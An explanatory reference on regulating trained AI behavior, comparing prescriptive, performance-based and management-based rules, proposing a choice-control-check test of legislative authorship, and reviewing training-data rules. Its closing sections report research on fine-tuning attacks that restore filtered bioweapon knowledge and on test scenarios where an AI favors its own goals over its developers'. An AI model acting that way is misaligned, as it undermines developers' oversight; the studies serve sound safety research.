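# Prescriptive, performance-based and management-based regulation of trained AI behavior

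## Three points at which law can reach a trained model

An AI model is a program that a company, called its developer, produces by training. In training, software runs a very large body of data through a mathematical structure and keeps adjusting that structure until its results improve. Assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models, and users ask them questions on which people disagree, about abortion, self-harm, fair hiring or how much risk a person should take. A model's value-laden behavior is how it responds to such questions. It may argue one side, set out several, decline to answer, or refer the user to someone else, and somebody could object to any of these responses.

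Legislatures have an interest in controlling a trained model's behavior, but this is unusually difficult because the behavior comes out of training and a statute cannot write it in directly. A statute can prescribe how the developer makes the model, set results that the model must show, or require the developer to run a process for managing risk. It can also state a broad principle and leave its content to guidance, supervision and enforcement. Governments have long used all of these forms to regulate factories, pipelines, food and banks. The forms differ in whether the legislature, the regulator (the public body that applies the statute) or the developer settles contested questions.

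### How a model comes by its behavior

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. The model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between them has a numerical strength called a weight. The training software compares the model's prediction of what comes next in a text with what actually comes next, then adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. It repeats this an enormous number of times, and nobody writes down the resulting rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of nineteenth-century romantic English poetry. A model that has processed enough of it can recognize and produce new poems in that style, though no engineer defined the style. Presumably the model learns how people write about immigration or taxes through the same process.

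The next stage is post-training, in which the developer trains the model further on material chosen to teach the conduct it wants: example answers, ratings of competing answers, or written principles for judging drafts. This changes the same weights that pretraining set. Post-training accounts for much of the difference between a raw model, which continues whatever text it receives, and an assistant that answers politely and refuses some requests.

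Once the assistant is in use, the developer can still change its behavior without changing the weights. The developer, or a company that builds a product on the model, can place a standing instruction in front of every user's message, for example to present several views on political topics. Either can also add filters, which are separate programs that inspect questions or answers and block some of them. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage.

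No line in a trained model's code or weights sets out its view of gun control, so a legislature has no line to amend. The code mostly does arithmetic with the weights. *Taking Training Seriously* (Coglianese and Crum, 2024) recounts how engineers once tried to build intelligence into computers through hard-coded chains of conditional statements. A legislature could in principle have ordered a change to one of those. A trained model's conduct on gun control instead comes from a vast number of weights that also produce its grammar and its knowledge of geography. Researchers still understand the inner workings of models poorly, so nobody can reliably say which weights a lawmaker should want changed, or what else would change with them.

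Removing an unwanted input doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Coglianese and Crum (2025) consider a strict ban on AI developers' use of racial variables in a later article, *Leashes, not guardrails*. A model could still learn to discriminate from variables correlated with race, such as zip codes.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of open-source language models and classified the political leaning of the texts. All the datasets leaned left, and the pretraining data contained more politically engaged text than the post-training data. The political stances in the data correlated strongly with those of the models, and in most models this correlation was present before post-training and persisted through it. This suggests that a law aimed only at post-training would apply only after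 some of the slant had formed, though the correlation does not show that rebalancing a dataset would shift a model by any predictable amount.

Instructions and filters are a partial exception, since a statute could dictate the wording of an instruction or require a particular filter, but neither achieves much alone. An instruction to be fair takes effect only through the weights, which determine how the model interprets "fair", and a filter that blocks a bad answer can't supply a good one.

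### Planning, acting and output

If law cannot edit the model, it has to regulate the firm that makes it. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides an organization's activity into three stages, planning, acting and output, and classifies regulation by the stage at which it intervenes. Output includes both what a firm sells and its effects on others, such as the pollution it emits or the workers it injures. All regulation ultimately aims to change those effects, but a rule can apply well before they occur.

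A prescriptive rule applies at the acting stage. It specifies the data, method, design or other means a firm must use. For a chemical plant, it might specify a type of valve. Coglianese and Lazer call this technology-based regulation. A performance standard applies at the output stage. It sets a measurable result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical, and lets the firm choose how to achieve it.

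A management-based rule targets planning. It requires the firm to plan for, control and document its risks, without fixing the means or the measured result. One example is the American standard on process safety management, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted in 1992. US regulators had begun to look for new strategies after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984. Under the standard, a plant that uses listed chemicals above a set quantity picks its own safeguards, but it must analyze what could go wrong in each process, write procedures for normal running and for emergencies, certify those procedures every year and audit its compliance every three years. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals is limited even more strictly to planning. It requires firms to draw up a plan for using less of these chemicals, but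 doesn't require them to carry it out.

In the planning stage, an AI developer decides what its assistant should do and lists what might go wrong. In the acting stage, it collects data, trains the model and writes instructions. The output is how the finished assistant behaves when the public uses it.

The fit is imperfect in two ways. First, a valve of a given type does much the same job in every plant, but a prescribed dataset or training method leaves much of a model's behavior undetermined. Coglianese and Crum note that changing the configuration during training can cause wild fluctuations in what a model does, and that even the shuffling of the data can matter. A rule at the acting stage therefore controls the result less in AI than in pipe-laying. Second, engineers use "output" to mean the model's answers, while Coglianese and Lazer use it to mean effects on society. A legislature worried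 about slanted assistants presumably cares about what citizens come to believe and how they vote, which a test of answers does not measure directly.

### Means and ends, narrow and broad

*Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018) accounts for this second difficulty by classifying each legal command by two features. A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine developed the framework after the US pipeline safety regulator asked for advice on how to choose among types of rule. A command may concern means (take this action) or ends (reach or avoid this result). It may also be "micro", addressing a single contributor to the problem, or "macro", addressing the ultimate problem. American car regulation has both micro and macro rules. Hundreds of federal safety standards deal one by one with lighting, braking and other contributors to crashes. The fuel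 economy rules set an average for a maker's whole fleet without specifying weight or engine size.

The two features together give four cells, here with an industrial example from the committee in each.

| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Micro: one contributor to the problem | Prescriptive rule: build the pipeline from a specified grade of steel | Performance standard: limit sulfur dioxide emissions to a certain level |
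| Macro: the ultimate problem | Management-based rule: establish and execute a safety management program | General duty or liability: keep the workplace free from recognized hazards |

Under this scheme, a limit on slanted answers is a micro-ends rule because it covers one way an assistant might distort public debate. A developer could meet the limit while its assistant still distorted debate in another way.

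Everyday labels do not match the grid. The committee's list of common terms puts "performance-based regulation" under both micro-ends and macro-means, because many officials use the term for duties to run a management program. Cary Coglianese and Thomas Menzies, who worked on the study, complain in The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* that regulators have long relied too much on such ambiguous labels. An AI bill that its sponsors describe as performance-based may set no level of performance and require only that the developer write a plan. "Prescriptive" can mislead too, since a management-based rule also prescribes actions for managers to take.

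### Where principles, disclosure and liability belong

Principles-based regulation imposes binding duties in broad terms, such as a duty to treat users fairly. Scholars disagree on how to classify it. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) treats it as another name for performance-based regulation, because both specify results, "sometimes expressed as metrics, sometimes as principles", and leave the method to the firm. In the National Academies' grid, it seems to belong in the macro-ends cell instead. A broad duty with no measure attached resembles American employers' general duty to keep workplaces free from recognized hazards, which the committee puts in that cell.

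The second placement seems better for value-laden behavior. Once a performance standard is in force, a developer can find out before release whether its model passes, whereas under a duty to be fair it can only form a view and wait to learn whether the regulator or a court agrees. Regulators and courts, rather than the legislators who chose the word, then largely decide what "fair" means, case by case and after the fact. Guidance can reduce this uncertainty, and enough detailed guidance may turn a principle into something close to a performance standard or a prescriptive rule.

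How a disclosure duty is classified depends on its purpose. Suppose a law makes developers publish the written principles they use in post-training. If the aim is to inform users, the committee would class the duty as micro-means, because publication is a specified action that leads to an informed public. If the aim is to make the developer's own managers examine their choices more closely, the duty is an elementary form of management-based regulation, which is also how Coglianese and Lazer classify it. They add that full management-based rules go much further by also requiring the firm to develop plans and procedures from what it learns.

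Liability belongs with general duties in the macro-ends cell. It requires no particular precaution, but the prospect of paying for harm can lead people to take one, as in the committee's example of maintenance staff putting a small sign on a wet floor. According to *Three Ceilings* (2026), the European Commission formally withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in October 2025, leaving non-contractual claims to national law, while a revised Product Liability Directive extends strict producer liability (liability without proof of fault) to software from December 2026. Liability looks like a weak tool against political slant because it generally depends on a claimant who can show harm, and a voter who received a mildly lopsided summary of a tax plan would struggle to show any.

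### One goal in three clauses

Suppose a legislature wants assistants to treat contested political questions even-handedly. It could write a data or method clause:

> A developer that post-trains an assistant shall include in the training data at least 5,000 example answers to the questions in Schedule 1. Each example shall state the positions that Schedule 1 lists for its question, give them roughly equal space, and recommend none of them.

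Before a developer can start, the legislature, or a regulator acting for it, must fill in Schedule 1 by deciding which questions are contested and which positions on each deserve a hearing. It must decide, for example, whether to list the human cause of climate change and whether to include a position that one voter in twenty holds. The drafters have also decided that even-handed means equal space, not space in proportion to public support or the weight of the evidence. Public officials make these value choices in the open. But the drafters must also judge whether 5,000 examples of this form will produce the behavior, an engineering question they are badly placed to answer. The developer still controls the pretraining data, the rest of post-training and the standing instructions, any of which might outweigh the examples.

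A test clause leaves the engineering to the developer:

> No developer shall offer an assistant to the public unless independent raters, using the scoring guide in Schedule 2, judge that fewer than 5 in 100 of the assistant's answers to the questions in that Schedule favor one side.

The first decisions here concern measurement. Somebody has to choose the questions, write the guide, define who counts as independent, and settle whether the raters examine the bare model or the finished product with its instructions and filters. They also have to decide how to score a refusal, because an assistant that declines to discuss politics favors nobody. The limit of 5 in 100 is the most visible value choice, but perhaps not the most important one. Whoever writes the guide decides what counts as favoring a side, and a legislature could easily hand that job to a regulator or a technical body without noticing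 how much power it had given away. The developer can then use any method that gets the assistant under the limit.

The legislature could instead write a risk-plan clause:

> A developer shall identify how its assistant might treat contested political questions unevenly, state how much unevenness it will accept, take and test measures to stay within that limit, and record all this in a plan that it reviews every year and shows to the regulator on request.

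The legislature has to decide only the topic, the steps and the timetable before this clause can operate. The developer must decide nearly everything else before it can comply, including which questions are contested, what counts as uneven, and its acceptance criterion (the level of risk below which it may go ahead). One developer could define even-handedness as equal space and another as fidelity to expert opinion, and both could have complete plans while their assistants gave quite different answers to the same question. The regulator later judges whether a plan is good enough, but the clause gives it no measure except whether the steps are present.

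The difference matters when a new dispute arises, such as one over a referendum that nobody foresaw when the act passed. Neither Schedule covers the referendum until someone amends that Schedule, but the risk plan can cover it at the next review or sooner, on terms the developer sets.

### Statutes that mix the types

A legislature could enact all three clauses in one act, and real regimes do combine types. The committee notes that a single published rule can contain several commands, each with its own design. Its case studies covered pipelines in the United States and Canada and offshore oil and gas in the United States and the North Sea. Summarizing them for pipeline officials in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, Coglianese (2019) reported that regulators in every case used all the types, including prescriptive rules. The types can also overlap. If only one known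 method achieves a required result, a rule that requires the result leaves no more freedom than a rule that requires the method.

The European Union's AI Act, the most comprehensive AI statute when Coglianese and Crum surveyed the field in 2025, combines several kinds of rule. Article 5 bans certain practices outright, including social scoring by governments. Article 10 is a prescriptive rule at the acting stage, setting a mandatory standard for the "statistical properties" of the data that developers of certain AI tools may use in training. Article 9 requires risk management as a "continuous iterative process" throughout the life of a high-risk system. *Three Ceilings* reports that amending legislation has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include Articles 9 and 10.

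Coglianese and Crum favor management-based regulation as the main approach to AI, but they leave room for a narrow prescriptive rule within it. In their example, a user asks a chatbot for instructions for self-harm. A regulation might require a specified reply, such as information about a crisis hotline, while the developer continues to use its own risk management system to look for dangers that nobody has yet thought to specify.

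## What it takes for a legislature to be the author of a model's values

A law that requires assistants to answer questions about self-harm with a crisis hotline number leaves developers less to decide than a law that requires them to write a risk plan on the subject. Comparing regulatory instruments on this point requires a way to tell whether legislators made a value choice themselves or only prompted someone else to make it.

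The test below is original to this reference, and no court applies it. It has three conditions: choice, control and check. Legislators make the *choice* when the law itself settles the contested question. They have *control* when a different law would have produced different model behavior. There is a *check* when outsiders can tell whether the developer followed the choice, and who is responsible if it did not. Each condition can be met to a degree, and each applies to one contested question at a time, since a single act may settle whether an assistant can recommend a candidate but not how it describes the candidates' records.

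### Authors and addressees

In *Between Facts and Norms*, an article about his book of that name, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1999) writes that people both make the law, as its authors, and must obey it, as its addressees. He holds that they are autonomous only insofar as they can understand themselves, when they use their civic rights, as authors of the norms they must obey. Few citizens draft laws, so they must act as authors through institutions. Public discussion influences elected bodies, which turn that influence into statutes, and agencies carry the statutes out. Habermas concedes that real power departs widely from this picture.

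The choice condition comes from Habermas. If an act does not address whether an assistant should discuss assisted dying, citizens cannot regard the assistant's answers as something they decided through their representatives, however long they debated the act. But Habermas wrote about norms that the state enforces, and an assistant's refusal to discuss assisted dying binds nobody, because the user can ask elsewhere. His theory is a reason to trace statutes back to citizens, but it doesn't show that every behavior of a commercial product must be traceable to them too.

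Choosing a value is not enough to make a legislature its author, because legislators can write down a value that affects nothing. Pettit (2013), in *Democratic control*, a chapter of his book *On the People's Terms*, argues that a state is legitimate to the extent that its people control the order it imposes on them. Control requires their influence to be, roughly, individualized (each citizen has a share in it), unconditioned (it does not depend on the goodwill of those in power) and efficacious (it works). The influence must also push the state in a direction the people find acceptable. Having a direction distinguishes control from mere influence, as when a police officer in a busy intersection imposes a pattern on traffic that a bystander waving their arms would only affect.

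A law on training could easily change a model's answers without controlling them. If it made developers reshuffle their training data, for example, some answers might well change, but nobody could predict in which direction. One way to test for control is to imagine the same act with the opposite value written into it and ask whether the model's answers would move toward the new value. No developer trains the same model under two statutes, so the comparison is hypothetical, and judging it takes evidence about how models respond to whatever the act requires. Habermas and Pettit focus on the links between citizens and their government. The control condition adds two more, from the government to the developer and from the developer to the model, and the last seems the most likely to break.

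The idea of a check has a basis in the same tradition. A lecture handout from Colorado State University (2025) describes a democracy that leaves officials some discretion as long as the prospect of civic resistance constrains them. Citizens can resist only what they can find out about, and an assistant's general behavior is hard to see from outside because each user sees only their own conversations.

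### What courts let legislatures hand over

The US Constitution vests legislative power in Congress, but the courts let Congress give agencies discretion if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) applied this rule in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a challenge to a fund that subsidizes communications services for rural areas, low-income people, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies pay into the fund at a rate that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) recalculates every quarter, and Congress set neither a rate nor a cap. The majority upheld the scheme. Under its test, a court looks for a general policy, boundaries on the agency's authority, and standards that allow courts and the public to tell whether the agency followed the law. The policy and boundaries correspond to choice, and the standards correspond to check.

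The challengers wanted the statute to set a numerical limit on what the FCC could collect. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, answered that a hypothetical statute letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would contain a number but leave the agency with practically boundless power. The real statute told the FCC to collect what was "sufficient" for its programs, which Kagan read as both a floor and a ceiling. Similarly, a friend asked to order sufficient food for five people has not followed instructions if they order 500 boxes of pizza.

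Both examples apply to AI. An act that capped slanted answers at 90 in 100 would settle almost nothing, even though it contained a number. The pizza example works because "five people" gives the friend something to measure the food against. Congress gave the FCC similar points of reference. When the agency decides which services to support, it must consider how essential each one is to education, public health or public safety, and whether a substantial majority of residential customers already subscribe to it. An act that merely orders assistants to be "balanced", without specifying between which positions and in proportion to what, gives the regulator no such reference. If legislators specified both in the act, they could leave the numbers to a regulator and still satisfy the choice condition, even as new political disputes arose.

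In practice, American courts put few limits on how much Congress can delegate to regulators. The Harvard Law Review's comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) calls the nondelegation doctrine "remarkably lax" and counts only two statutes that the Supreme Court has struck down under it, both in 1935. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that no precedent prevents the Court from striking down another. For now, though, a statute could probably leave a regulator to settle most of the contested questions about a model's conduct and still survive review.

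German law is stricter. The legislature must itself decide essential matters, above all where a law interferes with basic rights. The German Federal Constitutional Court applied this principle to police software in *Automated data analysis* (2023). The state of Hesse had bought a system from Palantir that links police databases and searches them for connections between people, and officers used it in about 14,000 cases a year. The laws of Hesse and Hamburg put almost no limits on the data that the police could include. The court held that a legislature that wants to allow such analysis before any identifiable danger exists must itself set the basic limits on data and methods, and must expressly rule out self-learning systems. It was not enough for the police to configure the software to do only rudimentary cross-checking.

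The restraint the police showed in configuration may have been exactly what a careful legislature would have wanted, but they chose it themselves and could have dropped it without a vote. Similarly, an AI developer whose assistant already treats political questions even-handedly may be doing what legislators would have chosen, but that does not mean the legislature authored the assistant's conduct.

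The German court did let legislatures delegate technical details that need frequent updating, provided the authorities state their criteria in general terms, document them and publish them. People rarely know that the police have run their data through such a system, so they rarely go to court, and judges get few chances to refine the rules. Publishing the criteria partly makes up for this by letting data protection officers check the police against them. This reasoning fits AI assistants quite well, since users often cannot tell that an answer is slanted. The holding transfers less easily because it concerned police powers over personal data, and a private company's chatbot does not exercise state power. According to bidt, a Bavarian research institute on digitalization, the case was the first in which artificial intelligence had come before the court. Hesse used only a simpler algorithm,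 but the judges set their standards on the assumption that the police would use AI.

The European Union's written version of the rule is Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows a legislative act to give the European Commission power to supplement or amend the act's non-essential elements. The article reserves the essential elements of an area for the legislative act itself but does not define "essential". The act must also define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power it delegates.

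Little in these doctrines corresponds to control. A court reviewing a delegation can usually assume that an agency authorized to set a fee is able to set it, and that police officers are able to stop using a database. No one can assume that a developer ordered to make a model fair is able to do so.

### Two statutes that fall short

Two invented statutes show how the conditions can come apart. Both concern lawful but dangerous activities. Suppose a user asks an assistant how to prepare for swimming across a cold lake alone. Some people would want it to explain, and others would want it to talk the swimmer out of the idea. In a Freedom Act, legislators side with the people who want an explanation:

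> An assistant shall put an adult's freedom to choose ahead of the adult's safety when it answers questions about lawful but dangerous activities. A developer complies with this section if its published documentation states that the developer has considered this duty.

The legislators put freedom ahead of safety. If they had done the reverse, the developer would publish the same sentence and the swimmer would get the same answer, so the control condition fails. The check condition also fails, because an outsider can confirm that the sentence exists, but the act holds nobody accountable for an assistant that lectures the swimmer. The act might still have some effect, since a company could choose to follow the declaration, but it would be doing so voluntarily and could stop.

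An Approval Act has the opposite defect:

> A developer may not offer an assistant to the public until the Commissioner has approved the assistant's answers to questions about lawful but dangerous activities. The Commissioner may require any change to those answers and must publish each requirement.

This act would change what assistants tell people. One Commissioner might require a full explanation of cold-water training and a successor might require a refusal, and developers would have to retrain or filter their assistants each time. Yet the legislators don't control the value, because the act contains none that they could reverse. It gives the Commissioner a great deal of power to impose whichever value the Commissioner prefers. Outsiders can see what the Commissioner required and may be able to find out whether developers obeyed, but the legislature made no choice that they could compare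 the requirement with. The Commissioner is in much the same position as the FCC under the $5 trillion statute.

Legislators can also change a model's behavior by accident. If they limited every answer to 100 words to save electricity, many replies about cold water would probably lose either their warnings or their instructions. The law would affect how assistants weigh freedom against safety, though nobody who voted for it had considered that tradeoff.

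### Which details are essential

Legislatures delegate details in every field. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set air quality standards at the level "requisite" to protect public health, and the Supreme Court upheld that delegation in 2001. How much lung disease a country should accept is about as contested as any question an assistant might discuss, so it is fair to ask why a chatbot's treatment of politics deserves more of the legislature's own attention than air quality standards do.

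Courts deciding what a legislature may delegate look at the size of the power and the kind of question. The U.S. Supreme Court expects more guidance from Congress when an agency's action will affect the entire national economy than when the agency is defining a "country elevator", a type of grain store. The German Federal Constitutional Court allowed delegation where details were technical and soon out of date, but insisted on statutory limits because the interference with rights was serious. Together these cases suggest, roughly, that a detail is essential when people who agreed on all the facts would still disagree about it and the answer affects many people. Statisticians can work out how many raters a reliable test needs, but data can't settle whether a refusal counts as a neutral answer, and a popular assistant would apply the chosen rule in a very large number of conversations.

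The rule leaves a wide gray area. Deciding which questions are "contested", for instance, mixes facts about public opinion with a judgment about whose opinion counts. The rule also makes a weaker case for legislative authorship than an advocate might like, since air quality standards would count as essential too. It is therefore stricter than American constitutional law, and an act that fails it may still be valid. Trained behavior differs mainly in how easily the value choice can escape notice. People can measure the air against a published air quality standard, but a value choice inside a post-training procedure can stay hidden, particularly when the legislature has left it to a private firm.

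### A majority that imposes its ideology

A legislature could satisfy all three conditions and still use its authorship badly. Suppose a majority required assistants to describe its position on immigration as common sense and its opponents' position as extremism, and enforced the requirement well. Giving the legislature more control over the model's values would then make things worse for the minority. Someone who fears this might be relieved that statutes have so little influence on what a model learns.

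Habermas argues that private liberty and public self-government presuppose each other. Citizens need rights to communicate and take part before they can legislate together. He rejects both the idea that a majority may treat rights as mere tools of the democratic process and the idea that rights are simply an external barrier to it. On this account, a majority that used assistants to crowd its opponents out of public debate would damage the process that gave it any claim to authorship.

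In *On the People's Terms*, Pettit requires that each citizen have an equal share in control, which takes more than a right to vote. A discussion of his theory from IEET, a technology-ethics institute, uses the term "sticky minority" for people whom the majority consistently outvotes, such as members of a religious or ethnic group. The "tough-luck test" in the Colorado State University handout is relevant to these minorities. Under this test, losers should be able to regard a decision as bad luck, rather than resent it as the work of a hostile or indifferent will, if the system forces every government decision to register and balance rival claims, including theirs. The immigration law would almost certainly fail that test, even though it satisfied choice, control and check.

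The three conditions are a test of who makes a choice, not of who should make it. Legislators may have good reasons to leave a question to a regulator, to developers, or to users who pick their own settings, and free-speech law may forbid legislators from answering it themselves. Whatever the legislators believed they were voting for, the Commissioner decides what the assistant tells the swimmer under the Approval Act, and the developer decides under the Freedom Act.

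## Rules on what goes into the training data

A legislature that wants to determine a model's values could regulate the text the model is trained on. It could name permitted sources, exclude certain content, fix the balance between kinds of text, or require the whole collection to have certain statistical properties. A developer would then filter or reweight its data to match, and an inspector could examine the result before training began. Whether a model trained on compliant data would behave as the legislature intended seems to depend on whether the rule removes knowledge or tries to instill a value.

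### What existing rules specify

In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued the Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service, under which a developer must assess each source of training data before collecting from it. If more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful, the developer may not use that source. The developer must also filter the text it collects, using keywords, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and manual checks. An annex lists the risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values" and including discrimination. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

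A technical committee wrote both the 5 percent limit and the annex, which contains the value choices. Checking compliance takes fairly little work. The 2024 document calls for a manual check of at least 4,000 randomly chosen texts, and at least 96 percent of them must pass. A sample of that size estimates a failure rate near 4 percent to within about 0.6 of a percentage point, however large the collection is. The main weakness is the labeling, since two inspectors could easily disagree about whether a satirical essay is harmful.

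The amended text of Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires data for high-risk systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The data must also have "appropriate statistical properties", including, where applicable, for the people on whom the developer intends the system to be used. The developer must examine the data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against them. Coglianese and Crum class the rule on statistical properties as a prescriptive guardrail, but the full article is less prescriptive than that. It sets no numerical threshold, "appropriate" lets the developer choose the properties, and the list of things to examine resembles management-based regulation.

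These duties do not apply yet. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation, says they will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 to those embedded in products, instead of from August 2026. According to the National Law Review, the stand-alone group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 10 would generally not cover an assistant that only discusses abortion with the public.

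A hiring tool built on the same assistant would fall inside it. The AI Act defines training data as data used to train an AI system by "fitting its learnable parameters", according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy from the law firm Osborne Clarke. Read literally, this covers pretraining as well as post-training, but the company that builds the hiring tool may have no access to the pretraining data of a model it bought.

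California's AB 2013, a 2024 statute that took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary covers matters such as the data's sources or owners, whether it includes personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data (data that a program generated). The statute doesn't itself restrict what developers can train on. It helps outsiders check what went into a model, but it doesn't specify what values the data should reflect.

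### Who decides what counts as balanced

A statute that required "politically balanced" training data would be easy to follow once someone defined balance. Suppose 60 percent of the political texts in a collection lean left and 40 percent lean right. A developer can change the mix by sampling each group with a weight equal to its target share divided by its actual share. For a target of 50 percent each, the weights are about 0.83 for the left-leaning texts and 1.25 for the right-leaning ones. The developer can't calculate these weights without a target, which can't be derived from the data.

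The target could be equal shares or the parties' shares of the last national vote, though vote shares would change with every election and leave small parties with very little of the text. The drafters would also have to choose a unit, because a collection with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents could still differ greatly in the number of words or authors on each side. Someone also has to define the center before a classifier can label anything. A text in favor of public health insurance might count as left-leaning in the United States and as unremarkable in Britain. Ceron and colleagues found that every dataset they sampled leaned left, which presumably depends on a similar judgment.

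Article 10 partly avoids this difficulty by tying representativeness to the system's intended purpose and the people it affects. For a hiring tool, labor statistics can show what share of applicants are women, but no comparable source shows which opinions on abortion should appear in training data, or how often.

A statistically representative dataset can still produce an unfair system. Coglianese and Crum describe an experimental hiring algorithm that Amazon abandoned because it disproportionately recommended men. Its historical data contained far more male applicants than female ones, which may have reflected Amazon's past applicants fairly accurately. A legislature that requires "representative" data still has to decide whether the data should reflect the world as it was or as the law says it should be.

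### Why removing race does not remove discrimination

Deleting the column that records race can leave much of the same information in the training data, because zip codes and other correlated variables remain. Excluding a variable still seems simpler than balancing a collection, since a developer can delete the column and an inspector can confirm that it is gone.

Suppose a lender has records on two racial groups of equal size and equally good finances. In the past its staff approved 70 percent of applicants from group A and 40 percent from group B. Four fifths of group A live in the north of the city, and four fifths of group B live in the south. The lender deletes race from the records and trains a model on the applicants' addresses and the old decisions. In those records the approval rate is 64 percent in the north and 46 percent in the south, only because more applicants in the north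 belong to group A.

If the model approves new applicants at these rates, it approves 60.4 percent of group A and 49.6 percent of group B, which leaves about 11 points of the original 30-point gap. Many systems apply a cutoff instead. If this one approves everyone whose predicted chance is above half, it accepts all applicants from the north and rejects all applicants from the south. It then approves 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B, a gap of 60 points, twice the original, even though the model had no data on race.

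Adding more variables that correlate with race generally makes race easier to reconstruct. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) warns that AI models can infer private attributes that their data do not explicitly include. Language models learn from text full of indirect cues, so a rule that excluded every document naming a political party would probably still leave plenty of partisan vocabulary.

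A blunt ban on sensitive variables can also prevent developers from finding and correcting a model's unintended discrimination, as Coglianese and Crum point out in their article on leashes. The lender in the example cannot compare approval rates by race if it may not hold data on race. EU law allows some use of sensitive personal data to correct bias. The 2026 amendments moved the AI Act's provision on this from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that they also extend the legal basis in EU data protection law for certain bias-detection processing. A legislature concerned with equal treatment may do better to regulate how a developer uses a sensitive variable than to ban the variable.

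### Removing knowledge

In the experiments, data rules work best when the target is a body of specialized facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). The models had the same design and differed mainly in how the researchers had filtered the text.

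The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms from a list that another AI model had compiled from scientific papers. It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which let through more than 90 percent of the collection. A small classifier, trained on examples that experts and another model had labeled, could then read the remaining documents and decide which to discard. The strictest version of the filter skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document, 8.42 percent of those in the main pretraining collection. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computation used to train the model.

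The filtered models did no better than chance on a test that made them judge each possible answer separately. On ordinary multiple-choice questions they still beat chance, but did worse than the unfiltered model. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further on a smaller dataset, here 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training. According to O'Brien and colleagues, existing post-training safeguards had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps.

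The researchers did not give these models ordinary post-training, so they did not measure directly what would survive it. But fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text left the biology scores unchanged, and deliberate attempts to restore the biology knowledge mostly failed, even with 300 million tokens of biology text. Post-training on polite conversation therefore seems unlikely to restore it.

The filter affected what the models had learned, but they still used a passage containing the answer when the researchers put one in the prompt. An assistant with a search tool could get around the filter in the same way. A post-training safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, blocked many of these answers. No defense in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

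A statute based on this experiment could meet all three conditions for authorship fairly well. The legislature could name the forbidden subject, the filter would reduce the model's knowledge of it, and an inspector could rerun the filter and test the model. The drafters would still have to decide how much harmless biology to let the filter remove, because words such as "pathogen" also appear in medical textbooks.

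### Instilling a value

A disposition such as honesty is harder to filter in or out than a precise fact, because no small set of documents contains it. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this difference explains why their results look better than those of researchers who filtered out toxic text, some of whose models were less robust to certain attacks than unfiltered ones. They suspect that precise facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can display a general tendency without precise knowledge, and may need to have seen bad conduct to avoid it.

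*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea by training four models, the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance*, that differed only in their training text about AI systems. The first trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text after a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI. The third and fourth trained on ordinary text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents, including invented news articles, research papers and film plots. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly for the third model and well for the fourth.

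Each model then answered 4,174 questions that described a situation and offered a good and a bad action. In one, an AI designing its successor had to choose between its developers' goals and its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the questions. The researchers held out the rest to test whether the effect would extend to situations the documents didn't cover.

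| Text about AI in pretraining | Bad action chosen, covered questions | Bad action chosen, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

In this experiment, adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit spread to situations the documents had not covered. All four models then went through identical post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and much of the effect survived. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with added good examples chose the bad action in 9 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

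The model trained with bad examples also ended up behaving better than the one trained with ordinary text, though not as well as the one trained with good examples. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to correct. When they added the bad examples near the end of pretraining, they found lasting harm. A law that requires certain text without specifying when in training to use it could therefore make behavior worse and fail the control condition.

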